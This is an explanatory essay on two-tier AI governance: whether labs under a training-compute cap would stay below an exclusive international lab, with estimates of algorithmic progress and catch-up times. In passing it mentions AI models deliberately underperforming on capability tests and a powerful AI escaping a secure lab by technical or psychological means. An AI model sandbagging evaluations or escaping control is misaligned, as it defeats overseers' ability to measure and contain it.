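# Whether Capped National AI Labs Would Stay Below an Exclusive International Lab

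## The two tiers, the cap, and what staying below means

A two-tier regime for advanced AI is a proposed international arrangement in which governments would let one jointly governed laboratory, the international lab, build the most powerful AI systems. All national and private developers, the capped labs, would be subject to a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a single model. No government has set up such a regime. Its value would depend on the capped labs staying below the international lab for years while methods improve, staff change jobs and companies ask for exceptions.

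### Who may train what

Compute thresholds already exist in law, but they mostly trigger duties for developers. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, as Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A two-tier regime would instead ban training above the threshold, with a standing exception. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, mentions proposals to bar everyone from training above a top threshold except, for instance, a multinational consortium working on AI safety. The strictest version is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), in which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a single institution with a world monopoly on advanced AI.

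*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a looser version. A coalition of democracies, with the United States holding just over half the votes, would hire one or more AI companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. Member countries would train models above 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval, and under checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Each approval would be a carve-out, a permitted exception to the cap, so the cap is less absolute than it looks. Outside countries that verifiably stayed below the same threshold would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some of the project's models. Countries that refused would lose AI-related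 trade.

Advocates want the gap mainly for safety. A developer with close rivals loses ground every month it spends on testing, while one without them can stop. Forethought puts a high value on being able to pause for even a few months during very fast progress. The urgency comes from the premise that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, before they build systems far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses this premise to argue for a halt.

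Advocates also want fewer developers able to do serious damage. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that as more organisations become able to train dangerous models, coordination gets harder and accidents and misuse become more likely. A joint lab could also share what it makes. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that sharing a scientific result with one more member state costs almost nothing, which gives states outside the AI race a reason to join. Forethought concedes, however, that centralised development could concentrate power and slow innovation.

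### Why the cap counts compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the weights. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and each request takes far less compute than training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

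Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10,000 A100s running for a year. The largest runs probably passed that size in 2025, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

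Regulators care about the number because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers increase training compute, data and weights together. Practical abilities also improve, but less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

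Although people worry about capability, a rule meant to stop a model from being built should cap training compute instead, mainly because a developer can estimate compute before the run starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's design or data. Capability tests are also easier to game: results shift with small changes in wording, a developer can pick the tests, and a model can underperform on purpose.

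Heim and Koessler, however, defend a more modest use of a compute threshold than a two-tier regime would make. Compute tracks prediction error, error tracks capability, and capability tracks risk, each imperfectly. They therefore want a threshold to work as a first filter, followed by closer evaluation and the option of lifting precautions that prove unnecessary. A cap has no second stage, so whatever a capped lab builds below it is legal, however capable it is.

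From the start, capped labs would have some room to gain capability without exceeding the cap. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main large run, although later refinements such as fine-tuning can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The EU AI Act counts those refinements as well. Neither method counts the compute used for inference when users run the model, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how developers can shift compute from training to inference and get an equally capable system from a smaller training run.

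### Effective compute

Training compute alone does not fix how good a model is, because methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to express its growth: less compute for the same capability, or more capability for the same compute. Researchers combine efficiency and training compute into one quantity, effective compute:

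E = C × A

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, in which A equals 1. If a developer some years later needs only a quarter of the compute to match a base-year model, A is 4, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁶ base-year FLOP. Economists adjust for inflation in a similar way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, released about four years earlier.

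The formula is simple and the measurement is not. A has no value until someone chooses a yardstick of performance, and Heim and Koessler find no agreement on which yardstick to use or at what stage of a model's life to apply it. They advise regulators against writing effective compute into rules for now. It is still the right quantity for comparing the two tiers, and dividing one tier's effective compute by the other's gives:

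E_int / E_cap = (C_int / C_cap) × (A_int / A_cap)

So the gap between the tiers is the compute ratio multiplied by the efficiency ratio. If every method is shared, both tiers have the same A, so the efficiency ratio is 1 and only the compute ratio separates them. An international lab that trains with ten times the capped amount of compute then always has ten times the effective compute of a capped lab.

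Labs may not share everything they discover. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. An international lab that kept its discoveries secret would push the efficiency ratio above 1. The ratio can also drop below 1, because capped labs would be numerous, under commercial pressure, and strongly motivated to improve efficiency, the one kind of improvement the cap still allows.

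There is also evidence that a shared method can help the larger lab more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs: the LSTM, standard until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder target, which takes larger models. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the innovations they studied gave a combined efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold, compared with less than 100-fold at small scale.

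This would favour the international lab, but how much is unclear. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, tiny by current standards, and most of the other changes the team tested gave the same gain at every size. The result also depends on the baseline. The newer mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each input, has an advantage over LSTMs that seems to grow every year as models get larger, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Both tiers would begin with Transformers, so an extra advantage for the larger lab would have to come from a future method whose benefits grow with scale. An efficiency ratio of 1 is still a fair starting assumption when methods are shared.

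### Relative gap and absolute ceiling

"Staying below" can mean maintaining a relative gap or staying under an absolute ceiling. A relative gap is the difference in capability between the international lab's best model and a capped lab's best model on the same date. An absolute ceiling is a fixed level of capability that capped labs are never meant to reach, whatever the international lab does.

A regime can keep the capped labs behind the international lab without keeping them below a fixed level of capability. Pilz and colleagues show how with a model of three developers who have large, medium and small budgets and all benefit from the same efficiency improvements. At first, none of them can build a system with some "Capability X". As efficiency rises, the large developer reaches it first, then the medium one, and eventually the small one. The large developer stays ahead throughout because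 the improvements that let the others match its old results also improve its new ones.

The formula gives the same answer. Suppose the cap stays fixed, the international lab trains with ten times as much compute, and everyone shares methods. Once A has risen tenfold, the capped labs have the effective compute that the international lab had at the start. They are still behind by a factor of ten, and their lag in time is however long methods take to improve tenfold. But if a model reaches the forbidden level at effective compute E*, capped labs reach that level as soon as A equals E*/C_cap. This threshold doesn't depend on the international lab's compute, so no lead can keep capped labs below an absolute ceiling.

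The cap is set in operations rather than money, so cheaper chips don't raise the amount of computing it allows, but they let more developers afford a run that reaches it.

Policies can shift from one meaning to the other. The American AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, had the relative aim of keeping a large group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule expressed that aim as 10²⁶ FLOP, a number that stays fixed as the frontier moves.

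Some of the advocates' reasons for a gap require a relative gap, while others require an absolute ceiling. A lab needs a relative gap to have room to pause, and to offer products that other countries want because they cannot make them at home. Keeping dangerous systems out of many hands requires an absolute ceiling, because a model that can help design a pathogen can do so whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues argue that the leader can compensate by using its stronger models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before attackers do. They doubt that this works in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

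A steady ratio of effective compute may not guarantee a steady practical advantage, because the capped labs catch up on tasks where performance has a limit. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with ten times the compute gains almost nothing on that task.

### What could hold the tiers apart, and what could close the gap

Three conditions might keep the tiers apart, and each acts on a different part of the formula or at a different time. One is a widening lead, in which C_int keeps growing relative to the cap. Forethought wants the joint project to fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is decisively ahead. One such step raises the compute ratio only once, so a widening lead would take further steps, each more expensive than the last. A widening lead would not help keep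 the capped labs below an absolute ceiling.

Hard compute limits keep C_cap fixed, with enforcement strong enough that no capped lab can exceed it. They prevent the denominator of the compute ratio from growing, but they do not stop A_cap from rising.

Repeated revision of the rules lowers C_cap as A_cap rises. It is the only one of the three that can hold an absolute ceiling while methods keep improving, but the cap has to fall at least as fast as efficiency grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold growth a year. Each reduction in the cap also extends the rules to smaller organisations. Heim and Koessler expect the burden on start-ups and academics, and the cost of supervising them, to become an argument for raising thresholds instead.

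Some drafts try to slow A directly by restricting research that would raise capability per unit of compute or help developers evade the cap. *Article VIII*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, would restrict improvements to the methods behind frontier models, including efficiency improvements.

Four forces work in the other direction:

- Better algorithms raise A_cap, so a capped lab gets more from the same legal amount of compute.
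- Copying from released models, either through distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) or by building on open-weight models that anyone can download, gives a capped lab capability that someone else's compute paid for.
- Staff who move take methods with them and pull the efficiency ratio back towards 1.
- Lobbying for carve-outs raises C_cap for whichever developer wins the exception.

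Nobody has run a two-tier regime, so the evidence on these forces comes from cases that resemble it only partly. Export controls have limited the chips that Chinese developers can buy, but they set no legal maximum for a training run. The leak of centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company, involved a multinational enterprise, but building centrifuges takes far longer than copying a file.

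## The MAGIC proposal for one exclusive international lab

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so, while narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would stay legal. Hausenloy and colleagues published the idea in 2023. They sketched how the regime would work once in place, and set aside whether governments would accept it and what laws the ban would need.

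The MAGIC proposal favors a monopoly over rules that test a model only after a company has built it. A system may gain dangerous abilities during training, and governments do not wait for someone to make a new biological weapon before imposing controls. Supervisors would have to watch the training run and be able to abort it, which the proposal argues is possible only in one central facility.

### Two thresholds and their enforcement

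Hausenloy and colleagues define MAGIC's monopoly as research beyond a certain capability level, but they would enforce it through training compute, for which they suggest two thresholds. A training run that reached the lower "Frontier Threshold" would come under national oversight, with closer monitoring, reporting and audits. A run that reached the higher "Horizon Threshold", which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal by default for anyone except MAGIC. They give no figure for the lower threshold.

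This was a low cap even in 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the cap. Since the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a government that introduced the cap now would have to make its leading companies cut the compute of their largest runs by a factor of more than a hundred.

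Enforcement would start with cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers. Each member state would order the providers on its territory to block oversized runs, and members would check on one another. The MAGIC proposal argues that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. But a provider can track only the jobs on its own machines, so a developer could evade the limit by splitting a run among several providers or using its own data centre. The proposal also suggests that data centres disclose large runs to international auditors, which would cover part of that gap.

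In the longer run, members would also keep a directory of AI chips and deny the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The paper cites an estimate by Heim that in 2023 perhaps 30 organisations could assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model, and predicts that this number will grow as chips get cheaper.

Some versions of MAGIC would include a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that outsiders could use remotely while its operators monitored what they ran. The MAGIC proposal does not settle whether these users could exceed the cap. If they could, the bank would be an exception to the cap, but the regime would still control the hardware.

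### How MAGIC would respond to the closing forces

Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that better algorithms are the main weakness of a compute cap, and they propose lowering the cap over time. They specify no mechanism for doing so, such as a timetable, a measure of efficiency that would trigger a cut or a voting rule. Capped labs would also remain free to do efficiency research, some of which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would outlaw. Each discovery would raise A_cap, and MAGIC could only respond afterwards.

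The defence against copying is stronger, at least at first. MAGIC would keep its sensitive systems off the internet, so a capped lab could not query them to distil their capabilities into its own models. That protection would weaken if MAGIC succeeded, because the proposal envisages member states eventually using MAGIC's general-purpose systems throughout their economies.

The proposal relies on vetting research findings before MAGIC shares them, even with scientists from member states. The danger is that MAGIC, in trying to make AI easier to control, might find ways to get the same capability from a smaller opaque model. Applying those methods to the largest existing models would make them much more capable. A capped lab would gain a great deal from such a method, since it cannot legally add compute. The proposal does not specify who would do the vetting or by what test, so this safeguard,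 too, is only an intention.

The rules for staff are more concrete. Scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects after they leave. They would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring. The proposal's precedent is the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret while employing about 130,000 people at its peak, although Soviet spies inside it did pass on bomb designs. The rules restrict what leaves MAGIC, but they do not stop researchers from moving between capped labs and spreading efficiency gains there.

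The proposal's only defense against lobbying is shared benefits, which it offers to states. Members would receive scientific discoveries, later a share of the economic gains, and a say over a technology that a few companies now control. The proposal calls for a mechanism to distribute these benefits but does not design one. It describes the likely first products as narrow scientific systems that build on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. Since narrow AI would stay legal elsewhere, a country might get many such products without joining. A company that lost its frontier business would get nothing in return, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for an exception. The words "by default" in the Horizon rule leave room for one, but the proposal does not specify who could grant it.

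### A lab that may have to stand still

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to reproduce that capability in provably safe designs. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable models. If it could not show that its models were safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

If the proof does not come, MAGIC stays at the level of GPT-4, with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, while capped labs train with 10²⁴ FLOP and keep improving their methods. Once A_cap reaches 20, a capped lab has as much effective compute as MAGIC's best model, and the international lab has lost its lead even though no one has broken a rule. This would take a little under three years if efficiency triples each year, as estimated earlier.

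Safe designs would probably make MAGIC less efficient as well. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safety reduces performance, and concede in a footnote that the safer designs they have in mind could not compete with opaque models that use more compute. MAGIC could compensate by using more compute, since no cap applies to it. But it would need that compute just to match existing models, and it could not go beyond them until it had shown that the result was safe.

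Lowering the cap as fast as efficiency rose would solve the problem, because MAGIC could then wait indefinitely without losing its lead. The design therefore depends most on lowering the cap this way, but the MAGIC proposal provides no procedure for it. MAGIC could also scale up quickly when a capped lab came close, but doing so without proof of safety would break the rule that justifies its exemption.

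MAGIC does not need to stay ahead if its main purpose is to keep everyone below an absolute ceiling. But according to the proposal, exclusive resources and cutting-edge research would attract the best scientists, and new discoveries would attract member states. A lab that had made no progress for three years would find it harder to attract either.

### The compute-cap treaty and A Narrow Path

Miotti (2023), one of MAGIC's three authors, developed the plan further in *Taking control*, written before the British government's AI Safety Summit that year. *Taking control* keeps the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, calls it the "moratorium threshold", and sets a lower "danger threshold". A company must give regulators positive evidence that a system above the danger threshold is safe before building it. Miotti admits that AI experts do not know how to produce such evidence. If regulators applied the rule strictly,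 hardly anyone could train between the two thresholds, and the lower one would become the cap in practice.

In this version, MAGIC sets and updates the moratorium threshold itself. A threshold that is too high would let someone build AGI outside MAGIC, and one that is too low would hold up harmless work. (The paper reverses these two cases, evidently by mistake.) Letting MAGIC decide makes it easier to revise the threshold quickly. But it also lets the organisation with most to gain from a wide gap between itself and other labs decide how tightly to restrict them, which capped labs and their governments would be bound to point out.

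The draft treaty that accompanies the plan is more precise than the plan about the ban but much vaguer about the lab. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for both military and civilian purposes. The danger threshold would start at 10²¹ FLOP. The ban on possession would bar a capped lab from downloading an open-weight model trained with more compute than the cap allows and building on it, which a ban on training alone would permit. The treaty would also have made it illegal to run GPT-4.

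Under the draft treaty, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve. The draft has no formula for revising the threshold and no rule for what happens if states disagree. In that case, the old threshold would presumably stay in force while algorithms kept improving. The draft defines "algorithmic improvement", but none of its obligations restricts it.

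The treaty commits states only to negotiate in good faith about creating an international agency, which could later adjust the thresholds. The agency would study very powerful AI and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Read literally, the treaty doesn't exempt the agency from the ban in the meantime, so no lab could exceed the cap.

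*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI with Miotti as lead author, again proposes an international lab but puts restrictions first. Its first phase is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for 20 years. The main rules, which David Wood lists in his blog post *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (dw2, 2024), include licences for training, computing facilities and applications, and a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. The second phase sets up international institutions, including a joint research lab called GUARD.

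The ban on AI that improves AI could slow the growth of efficiency, which MAGIC's compute cap would not do. But the ban would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips while they cannot easily see what software a research team is using. People would also keep improving algorithms by hand, so the plan would still need to lower its compute limits over 20 years.

### Two projects with looser limits

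Forethought's international project would also limit outsiders, but at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. It relies heavily on paying countries to comply. Those that stayed below the limit would together own 10% of the project, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

The project could change its threshold as algorithms improve, and unlike MAGIC it has a voting system. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and all others need a simple majority. The draft does not list the threshold as a major decision, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. Unless members agreed to treat the threshold as a major decision, the United States alone could raise or lower the limit for every other country. That would allow fast revision but give the other members less reason to accept the result.

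The project might stay ahead in compute without a cap by outspending its rivals. But Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and doubts that politicians would easily spend that much on one project, let alone ten times more. It also considers a scenario in which algorithmic efficiency rises by five orders of magnitude within a year. If only an outsider achieved that gain, a tenfold lead in compute would not keep the project ahead.

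This is why the project would approve large training runs only if the resulting model could not automate AI research. But the check applies only to runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency rose enough for a smaller model to automate research, its developer would not need approval. So the project needs a limit on outsiders, and that limit has to fall before smaller models can do this.

Belfield's proposal starts with a pilot project run by a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, rather than with a cap on outsiders. The partnership would expand if the pilot went well and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Meanwhile, other developers would work under regulation, with 10²⁶ FLOP as the usual trigger for extra scrutiny. That threshold is meant to rise over time so that it covers only a few of the largest systems, whereas MAGIC's is meant to fall. A rising threshold suits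 a regulator with limited staff but cannot serve as an absolute ceiling.

Belfield instead relies on controlling access to chips. A country without a certified system of AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips, and a company that refused oversight could not accumulate them. He also expects cost to exclude most developers. He estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030 but would take tens of millions of top-end chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. This would shut out universities and start-ups but not the largest technology companies, so the partnership would have to absorb those companies to become exclusive. He grants that the case for his plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

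### The case against exempting one lab

Opponents of exempting the international lab from the cap argue that if training just above the cap is safe, countries will want to do it for their own important projects, and nobody will have a good reason to forbid them. If it is dangerous, it is dangerous for the international lab too, because a system that escapes human control is just as harmful whoever owns it. Governments may also find it easier to accept a cap that applies to everyone than one that exempts somebody else.

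Danger depends on the number of developers, which the dilemma leaves out, as well as on the model. If, for illustration, each developer who trains above the cap had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1% with one developer and about 18% with 20. Governments that might accept the risk from one developer could find it unacceptable to let many take it.

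A single lab would also be easier to guard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Better security would help maintain the gap, because whoever steals a model's weights benefits from all the compute that went into them. It would do less to contain an AI that tries to escape. Wood points out that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks, and that a powerful AI might find technical or psychological ways to get out.

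The MAGIC proposal would also restrict the exempt lab, which could go beyond existing capabilities only in small steps, after proof of safety. These terms make the exemption far less dangerous than an unrestricted one. But as long as nobody can supply that proof, they would also keep MAGIC near its starting point and so limit its lead over the capped national labs.

Wood considers one more argument for a single lab, that a pause for everyone could not last. Better hardware and software would eventually let reckless groups build superintelligence, the argument goes, so a careful group should build it first. He replies that a pause might last longer than critics expect, partly because narrow AI could help inspectors monitor developers. He would first stop everyone from taking the specific steps that might lead to superintelligence, and would allow a single global lab only if scientists became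 much better at predicting what a new system can do.

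## A fixed cap under measured algorithmic progress

If governments left MAGIC's cap unchanged, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, would determine how long a capped lab remained unable to build a given model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of that rate from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

### How researchers measure the rate

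Researchers track how much training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of capability. They use each model's training compute, score on some test and release date. The simplest method is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and measure how fast the compute falls. The alternative is to fit one equation linking compute, capability and date to all the models at once.

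Developers often keep their training compute secret, so most studies rely on estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains that the institute estimated the compute of some of the largest models from their benchmark scores. Using those estimates to measure efficiency would be circular, because they already assume a relation between score and compute.

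The early measurements came from image recognition. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 program, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year.

### Estimates for language models

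The standard figure of 3-fold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a scaling law:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the error that remains however large N and D are. The paper then replaces N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a recent model behaves like an older one with more weights and data. The growth rates that best fit the models imply that the compute needed for a given error falls about 3-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval, recalculated on newer data, is 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

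The equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, calls this clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The estimate covers only pre-training.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the simpler method to newer models, released between 2023 and 2025. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The slopes range from about 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another, with a median of 16-fold. Scher also calculated a mean, weighting each level by how informative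 he judged it to be, and got 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The 60-fold figure is therefore one way of averaging very noisy data. Scher's own overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A commenter objected that newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher dropped both and reran the analysis, the mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the objection about the two models.

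Ho's own best guess in 2026 is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It is an informal judgement based on a survey of the literature, and it counts all training, including post-training (the refinement of a model after its main run). The three central figures therefore measure different things. The lowest covers pre-training up to 2023, while the higher two include the later improvements that turned raw language models into reasoning systems. Someone setting a cap today would be rash to assume that only pre-training progress will continue.

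### Why catching up is faster than leading

Scher distinguishes two rates of algorithmic progress. The catch-up rate is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. The frontier rate is how quickly better methods would advance the most capable models for a given growth in compute. The catch-up rate is easier to measure because someone has trained both the old model and a later one that matches it with less compute. Measuring the frontier rate requires estimating what a developer would have achieved by scaling up old methods.

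Catching up is probably faster, because once a strong model exists, developers can use it to produce training data for smaller ones. Other developers also know that the capability is possible, which encourages them to pursue it, and they may learn some of the methods behind it from leaks or publications.

A capped lab trying to match the international lab is catching up, so the higher rate seems to apply. But Scher measured it in a market where developers could buy access to their rivals' best models or download them. If the international lab kept its models offline, capped labs would lose part of that advantage.

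Nobody knows how much of the measured progress comes from distillation. Ho gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a larger model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute, a gain of more than 30-fold from distillation alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, however, left out models known to be distilled and still estimated progress at 6-fold a year, and including them made little difference. This is only weak evidence that distillation is unimportant, because developers often don't disclose whether they used it, and some distilled models probably remained in the data.

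Distillation also has a limit that better algorithms do not. Ho points out that it reduces the resources needed to reach existing capabilities but does not let a developer reach new ones. Capped labs that relied on distillation could quickly follow the international lab but not overtake it.

### How long a fixed cap would hold

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in both the MAGIC proposal and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The latter is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Barnett work. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run of this size costs around a million dollars and uses about a quarter of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025.

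This section uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the frontier. That is the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4 and was the largest figure cited in late 2025. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. The frontier has probably moved since. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The frontier run is 500 times the cap. If both tiers share methods and start from the same level, a capped lab matches the frontier model once A has risen 500-fold. With A growing g-fold a year, this takes:

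years = ln 500 / ln g

It would take 5.7 years at 3-fold annual growth, 2.7 years at 10-fold and 1.5 years at 60-fold. Nesov's larger figure adds less than a year in each case, so uncertainty about the growth rate matters far more than uncertainty about the size of the largest run.

Grok 4 may also be easier to match than one would expect from its compute. Scher's critic said the developer of its predecessor, Grok 3, was widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the same were true of Grok 4, and a developer with the best methods could have matched it with a third of the compute, capped labs would match it a year sooner at 3-fold annual algorithmic progress.

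If the international lab also keeps its training compute fixed, these figures are the permanent time lag between the tiers. At 60-fold growth, an international lab that paused for 18 months while the capped labs kept improving their methods would lose its whole lead.

The lag lengthens if the international lab's compute keeps growing. Suppose its largest run grows k-fold a year while the cap stays put. For a model that it releases after t years, the lag is:

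lag in years = (ln 500 + t × ln k) / ln g

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, each year of growth adds almost 18 months to the lag if A grows 3-fold a year, but less than five months if A grows 60-fold. The table shows the lag after five years of this growth and the reduction in the cap that an absolute ceiling would require.

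| Yearly growth of A | Years until capped labs match a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model | Lag behind the international lab's model of year five, with 5-fold compute growth | Cap needed after five years to hold an absolute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 13.0 years | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 6.2 years | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 3.5 years | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

Five years of 5-fold annual growth would be hard to achieve, because the international lab would need a run of about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, seven times what Nesov expects the largest run of 2031 to use. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. An international lab growing at that rate would add ten months to the lag each year if algorithmic growth were 3-fold, and less than three months if it were 60-fold. A lab waiting for proof of safety under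 MAGIC's rules might add nothing to the lag.

### The cost of an absolute ceiling

If governments lowered the cap in step with A to hold an absolute ceiling, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years of 3-fold annual growth. MIRI calculates that 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The same 16 chips could reach the lowered cap in three days, and a single H100 could reach it in about seven weeks.

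A limit that low begins to affect people who are not developing advanced AI. MIRI set the threshold for monitoring training runs at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. A falling cap would reach that level after about four years if algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year, and after two years if it grew 10-fold. Inspectors would also have to find much smaller groups of chips. The draft agreements try to address this with separate limits on unmonitored clusters.

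The figures for faster growth are harder to take literally. At 60-fold growth, the cap after five years would allow less than a tenth of a second of work on the 16-chip cluster. Scher's data cover little more than two years, and nobody has shown that such a rate can last for five. Ho is uneasy even about his own 10-fold figure, because it implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, although the two designs are not very different.

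Barnett expects compute limits to fail completely if a single consumer graphics card becomes enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Governments can lower the cap to offset new methods, but they could hardly make people forget them, and Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

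### Gains that depend on scale

The worked example assumes A is the same for models of every size, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain in logarithmic terms: the move to Transformers (352-fold) and a better balance between model size and training data (3.7-fold). The many smaller changes they tested, such as new activation functions and optimizers, together improved efficiency less than 10-fold.

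Over the same period, training budgets grew about 4-fold a year. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore have come from developers applying a few good ideas to ever larger runs. A capped lab cannot make its runs larger, so it would get new ideas but miss the gains from scaling up old ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

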